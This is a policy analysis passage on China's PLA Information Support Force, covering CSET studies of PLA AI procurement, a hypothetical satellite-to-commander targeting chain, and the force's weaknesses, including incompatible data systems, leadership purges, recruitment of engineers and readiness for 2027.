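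CSET's two procurement studies are the best public evidence on who supplies the PLA with AI and what it wants. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the military still took 11 of the top 15 places. But almost three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

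Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The "AI-related" category was broad and included virtual reality, logistics systems and data collection, so the totals do not measure spending on AI models.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years and manually reviewed a large subset for uses in command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted software that would combine data from many sources and help officers make decisions. One request was for the "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location", and another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Deadlines were often three to six months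 away and budgets were small, which suggests experiments and prototypes more than finished systems.

Neither study can show how much of this the ISF is buying. McFaul and colleagues sorted the contracts by supplier, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because the material is sensitive and no longer online, so a reader cannot trace a request back to the unit that issued it. Neither study mentions the ISF in its summary or methods. The ISF existed for only about the last eight months of the two years, and its units would have done any earlier buying as part of the SSF. The studies show strong demand for the tools that would run on the ISF's networks, but not that the force develops or chooses them.

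### An illustration: from detection to recommendation

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese satellite photographs an American destroyer east of Taiwan, and a theater commander receives a recommendation about the ship a few minutes later. The assessors' claims can be matched to the steps in this case.

| Step | Who does it, according to the assessors | Evidence for an ISF role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A satellite photographs the ship | Aerospace Force, which supports most Chinese satellites | None |
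| The image reaches the ground and crosses the network | ISF | Documented for the cables, inferred for the satellite link |
| Someone puts the data into a common format | Probably the ISF | Inferred |
| Software combines the image with other reports and identifies the ship | Unclear; universities and companies build such software | Speculative |
| A recommendation appears in the command software | Probably the ISF, if it runs the Integrated Command Platform | Inferred |
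| An officer decides what to do | Theater command or Joint Staff Department | None |

The first step could also begin with a radar, an aircraft or a patrolling ship, which would involve other services. The last step is the clearest, because Epstein and Nelson placed command decisions with the theater commands and the Joint Staff Department when the SSF still existed, and no later assessor assigns them to the ISF.

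The fourth step, in which the software combines the reports, would use AI the most, and it is the step the assessors know least about. A newspaper report republished by Magzter gives some evidence about who builds the software. It describes a contract that the PLA awarded to Shanghai Jiao Tong University for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects many sensors to many weapons. The contract was one of 14 public defense contracts for AI-related systems that the university won in 2023 and 2024. Another was for tracking fast-moving targets with layered AI models.

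Graham and Singer's account implies that the ISF would operate such software in a war, as does the Pentagon's doubtful statement that the force centralizes technical intelligence. But a theater command's own intelligence staff could equally operate it, using data that the ISF delivers.

If the ISF only carries the data, its failures would leave a commander with a late report or none, but if it also runs the software that combines the reports, its mistakes could lead the commander to fire at the wrong ship.

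## Weaknesses the assessors identify

Most of the weaknesses the assessors describe belong to the PLA as a whole, and the ISF either inherited them or has orders to fix them. Evidence about the ISF's own performance is scarce, and the best of it comes from Chinese state television.

### Incompatible systems and data

The oldest complaint is that the services' equipment does not work together. According to Wuthnow, the 2018 *PLA Daily* article that called for common data standards also described "conceptual, organizational, and technical obstacles" to the network information system. The senior colonel Wuthnow quotes was still complaining about this in 2024. The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* describes a legacy of "vertical silos" and money spread thinly across them, which Chinese writers compare to sprinkling pepper.

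A staff officer can work around some of this by reading two screens and telephoning a colleague, but that is harder to do in software. Suppose the Navy and the Air Force are both tracking a destroyer moving at 30 knots, or nearly a kilometer a minute. If the Air Force's reports arrive two minutes late and the Navy's system cannot read their time stamps, the two positions will be almost two kilometers apart. The software may then show two ships, or confuse the destroyer with a nearby freighter. A better AI model does not solve this problem or a similar one in training, where examples that one service labeled by ship class and another labeled only as "surface contact" can't go straight into one dataset.

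The Department of War expects that, after a missile strike on Taiwan, the PLA would struggle to find out what it had hit in time to decide whether to strike again, because the coordination involved is complex (p. 44). The department does not attribute this difficulty to incompatible equipment, so that link is an inference, but shared data and AI tools would speed up this kind of task.

Common data formats also help only if the networks can carry the data. Wuthnow cites a June 2024 study by Samuel Bresnick of CSET, in which Chinese sources reported difficulty keeping networks secure and maintaining "communications in future high-intensity conflicts". The ISF was then two months old, so the study is best read as describing problems the force inherited. CSET's later procurement studies show the PLA trying to buy software that combines data from many sources, which suggests that it still had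 trouble doing so in 2023 and 2024. The PLA is reportedly interested in running DeepSeek and Qwen on isolated networks, which could give it a capable model but not compatible data to feed into it.

### Complaints about the ISF's own support

The Takshashila Institution cites a July 2025 report by China Central Television that an ISF brigade asked the units it had supported for feedback after training in 2024. Some replied that its network support had "not been precise enough" and that it did not always deal with faults in time.

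The brigade's party committee concluded that its traditional practice of providing support from the rear no longer met the needs of frontline units. It sent specialists to learn what the different services required, then began placing small detachments inside combat groups, with a technical platform behind them. In the 2025 training, these detachments used drones to carry signals for helicopters and troops, and support boats to set up local networks for warships.

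This is the most direct evidence of a weakness in the ISF itself, since the criticism came from the force's users. But it concerns one unnamed brigade, and state television presented it as a problem the brigade was already solving. The account gives no figures for outages or repair times, so it doesn't show how bad the support was or how much it improved. In 2024, Wuthnow asked whether the ISF would work closely with the commands it serves, as the US Defense Information Systems Agency does through its field offices. The new detachments look like an early attempt to do that.

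Better support from the ISF would not make up for poorly trained users, and the services are responsible for that training. The Takshashila Institution notes that Chinese submariners often find their radar and targeting systems hard to operate, and that drone pilots have had trouble in the high winds of Tibet.

### The cost of reorganizing

The Department of War wrote in December 2025 that the PLA's cyber and other non-kinetic forces (those that use means such as hacking and jamming rather than explosives) "probably are still contending with organizational challenges" after the SSF's dissolution (p. 45). This assessment may not apply to the ISF. The department listed the ISF among the new arms, but the paragraph is about the difficulty of using cyber capabilities in a joint campaign, and cyber operations are mainly the Cyberspace Force's job. The department gave no example of an organizational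 challenge, and its report mostly covers 2024, when the new forces were less than a year old.

The transfer of mapping and weather units from the Aerospace Force was incomplete in February 2026, and it is still unclear how the ISF and the Cyberspace Force divide network defense. The Takshashila Institution says the Cyberspace Force is responsible for protecting deployed networks, but it also describes an August 2025 ISF drill in stopping a virus hidden on a USB drive. Such an overlap can lead each force to assume that the other is watching a particular part of the network.

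The creation of the ISF has probably also left PLA doctrine out of date. The PLA issued its current outline for joint operations in November 2020, more than three years before the ISF existed. According to the Department of War, PLA leaders have complained that they cannot update doctrine as they learn, and the previous generation dated from 1999. The PLA is still issuing dozens of more detailed texts under the 2020 outline. Wuthnow expects the PLA's joint doctrine to set out how the services, arms and theater commands should work together, but commanders may have to improvise until it does.

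### Oversight from a shrinking commission

Xi is busy and the CMC is short of technical expertise, so they may struggle to keep control of three forces instead of one. Wuthnow warned in April 2025 that without effective central management, the arms could become small fiefdoms whose leaders withhold embarrassing news. Something similar has happened elsewhere in the PLA. In March 2024, He Weidong, then a CMC vice chairman, criticized low-quality equipment and false reports to the CMC's leaders, according to the Department of War (p. 35). There is no public evidence that the ISF has hidden problems in this way.

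The ISF's leadership was not especially technical either. Its first commander, Bi Yi, is a career ground force officer. Wuthnow considered him qualified mainly because of an earlier post in the CMC's training department, which sets the requirements for joint exercises, and his time as deputy commander of the SSF. That background should help him understand what commanders need from a network, but should help less with deciding how to build one.

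Wuthnow thought the CMC's ability to cope would probably depend on the Joint Staff Department, which plans joint operations and would help match national units to the theaters' needs. Relying on the department looks less promising now than it did in early 2025. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) found in a CSIS study, *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, that Xi's purges had hit the department harder than any other organization directly under the CMC, reaching its chief, Liu Zhenli, and four deputies.

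On 28 August 2026 China removed Liu and Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, from the state CMC. That left two active members of a body that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The remaining members are Xi and, according to Lin and colleagues, Zhang Shengmin, a general with little operational experience.

These losses weaken the best argument for the reform. The ISF still has the higher grade and direct CMC access that Wuthnow expects to help it, but far fewer senior officers remain to act on its requests or settle its disputes with the services. How much the higher grade helps depends on who fills the empty posts. However, a smaller commission might decide faster, and Lin and colleagues think Xi could keep it small and give more power to the departments beneath it.

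### Dividing scarce units between theaters

The Eastern Theater commander, who would lead a war over Taiwan, does not control China's space, cyber, information or joint logistics units in peacetime. The PLA keeps them under central command because it has too few to give each theater its own. It might also need them for a natural disaster, a border crisis with India or a confrontation with Japan or the Philippines. PLA theorists also worry about "chain reaction warfare", in which a war in one place sets off crises in others.

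Wuthnow identifies two drawbacks. Theater commanders have fewer chances to train with units they would depend on in a war. Once a war began, the CMC and the Joint Staff Department would have to decide how much to send to the Eastern Theater and how much to hold back, while commanders elsewhere lobbied for their share.

This problem affects all four arms, and probably some parts of the ISF more than others. The force's cables and its brigades around the country are already in place, and fiber-optic lines in Tibet can't be moved to Fujian. Shortages are more likely in mobile detachments, repair crews and satellite capacity. The ISF's response to its users' complaints may make the shortage worse, since putting a detachment inside every combat group takes more specialists than supporting all the groups from the rear.

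### Competition for engineers

In 2024 Wuthnow questioned whether the ISF could recruit enough civilians to write software, integrate AI and develop new kinds of encryption while private companies were competing for the same people. The Department of War describes the same difficulty across the PLA, which wants science and engineering graduates even though civilian jobs often pay better, and the competition is probably pushing up personnel costs (p. 59). A shortage is plausible, but neither source gives a vacancy rate or salary comparison to measure it.

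The PLA has responded partly by training its own people. In May 2025 the defense ministry announced an ISF engineering university, with its main campus in Wuhan. The PLA built it from a college of the National University of Defense Technology and a communications school for noncommissioned officers. According to the Takshashila Institution, the university offers ten undergraduate majors, including software engineering, data science and command information systems. The major whose name comes closest to AI is "intelligent vision engineering".

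The university gives the ISF more control over what its future officers learn. But it was formed from two existing schools, so the number of graduates may not have grown much. It also can't do much to keep experienced engineers from leaving for better-paid jobs. The PLA already buys software from private companies, which eases the shortage but doesn't end it, because someone still has to install the software on closed military networks and repair it during a war.

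### Little reach beyond China's periphery

China has no joint headquarters that could lead a large operation far from home. The Department of War reports that different parts of the CMC manage overseas logistics sites, peacekeeping and foreign exercises, and that there is no systematic overseas command structure (p. 55). Wuthnow makes the same point and doubts that the ISF changes this. If the force does run communications and navigation satellites, it could support the Navy's antipiracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden, but supporting a major battle would be far more demanding.

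The reach of the PLA's own fiber-optic network is another limit. The network covers mainland China and extends to its artificial islands in the South China Sea, but ships beyond it depend on radio and satellites. China has begun launching large constellations of communications satellites into low orbit, and the department expects them to improve data links for deployed forces considerably.

This weakness concerns the PLA's strategy more than the ISF's competence, and it matters least for a war over Taiwan, because the island is close to the mainland and its cables.

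### What the purges did to the ISF's leaders

Lin and colleagues counted 101 generals and lieutenant generals whom Xi had purged or may have purged since 2022. The PLA had officially removed 36, while the other 65 were missing or had failed to appear at events they should have attended. The purges affected the support forces less than the services. As of February 2026, the ISF had kept its commander but had probably lost its political commissar, the party official who leads a unit jointly with its commander.

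Two days after the CSIS study appeared, the national legislature removed nine serving officers as delegates, including the ISF's commissar, Li Wei, according to Stratfor's *China* (2026). The Department of War treats such expulsions as an indicator of the purges, and Li's removal supports the CSIS assessment, although losing a seat is not a conviction.

The ISF lost an advantage when Li fell. Wuthnow had pointed out in 2024 that Li personally held theater grade, above the force's own, which should have helped him lobby for it. The effect on daily operations was probably smaller, since the commander stayed and commissars mainly handle party work and personnel. However, the CSIS database leaves out officers below lieutenant general, so it would not show a purge among the major generals and colonels who do much of the work of running such a force.

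### Unready by 2027, or only slower?

Xi wants the PLA to reach a set of modernization goals by 2027, its centenary. China has not published the main requirements, so it is hard to say what would count as failure. The Department of War believes the requirements include being able to win a war over Taiwan with acceptable losses, even if the United States intervenes.

The department mostly sees delay as the worst effect of the corruption investigations. In December 2024 a defense official said the investigations might have hampered progress toward the goals, according to EurAsian Times' *Corruption ‘Puncturing’ PLA! Beijing Slams Pentagon Report*. A year later the department wrote in its report that the removals likely had implications for the goals, but that the PLA's continued progress made it difficult to tell how significant they were. It also thought the campaign could improve readiness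 in the long run. Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) summarizes that edition's theme as "simultaneous disruption and progress".

*PLA Daily* has gone further, arguing that the expulsion of Zhang and Liu would help the military accomplish its missions, as The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) reported. As the military's own newspaper, it had little freedom to say otherwise. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow (2026) makes part of this argument from a more independent position, writing that biographical records suggest most of the purges were meant to clean up corrupt parts of the PLA so that it would be ready for combat by 2027. Even if that was Xi's aim, the purges could still leave the military less prepared in 2027.

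Lin and colleagues have the most concrete evidence of harm. In 2024 the PLA launched two large exercises around Taiwan, each within three or four days of the event that provoked it. In 2025 it took 19 days to launch the April exercise and 12 to launch the December one. The April exercise seemed hastily organized, and the Eastern Theater Command did not announce its name until the second day. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and the PLA held none of the more complex multi-service exercises, down from four in 2024. Yet the PLA's overall activity in the region increased in 2025.

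The purges may not explain all of this, since Beijing may have had diplomatic reasons for waiting or for training less with Russia. But one would expect this pattern if acting commanders could handle routine work but struggled with complicated joint operations. Those operations also depend most on the ISF's networks.

The damage from missing commanders seems partly reversible. The December exercise, which followed the appointment of a new Eastern Theater commander, looked more like those of 2024. In November 2026, The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing had revealed new theater commanders. The new commanders have little more than a year to learn their jobs before the end of 2027. Incompatible systems will probably take longer to fix than empty posts, because Xi can appoint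 a general in a day but the services have to replace or adapt existing equipment.

The available evidence that the PLA would be slower is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would be unready, although no exercise can show how its networks would hold up under attack. The Department of War judged that, as of 2024, China's leaders were probably unsure whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States (p. 44). Wuthnow thinks that this doubt helps deter an attack and that a well-functioning ISF would reduce the doubt.
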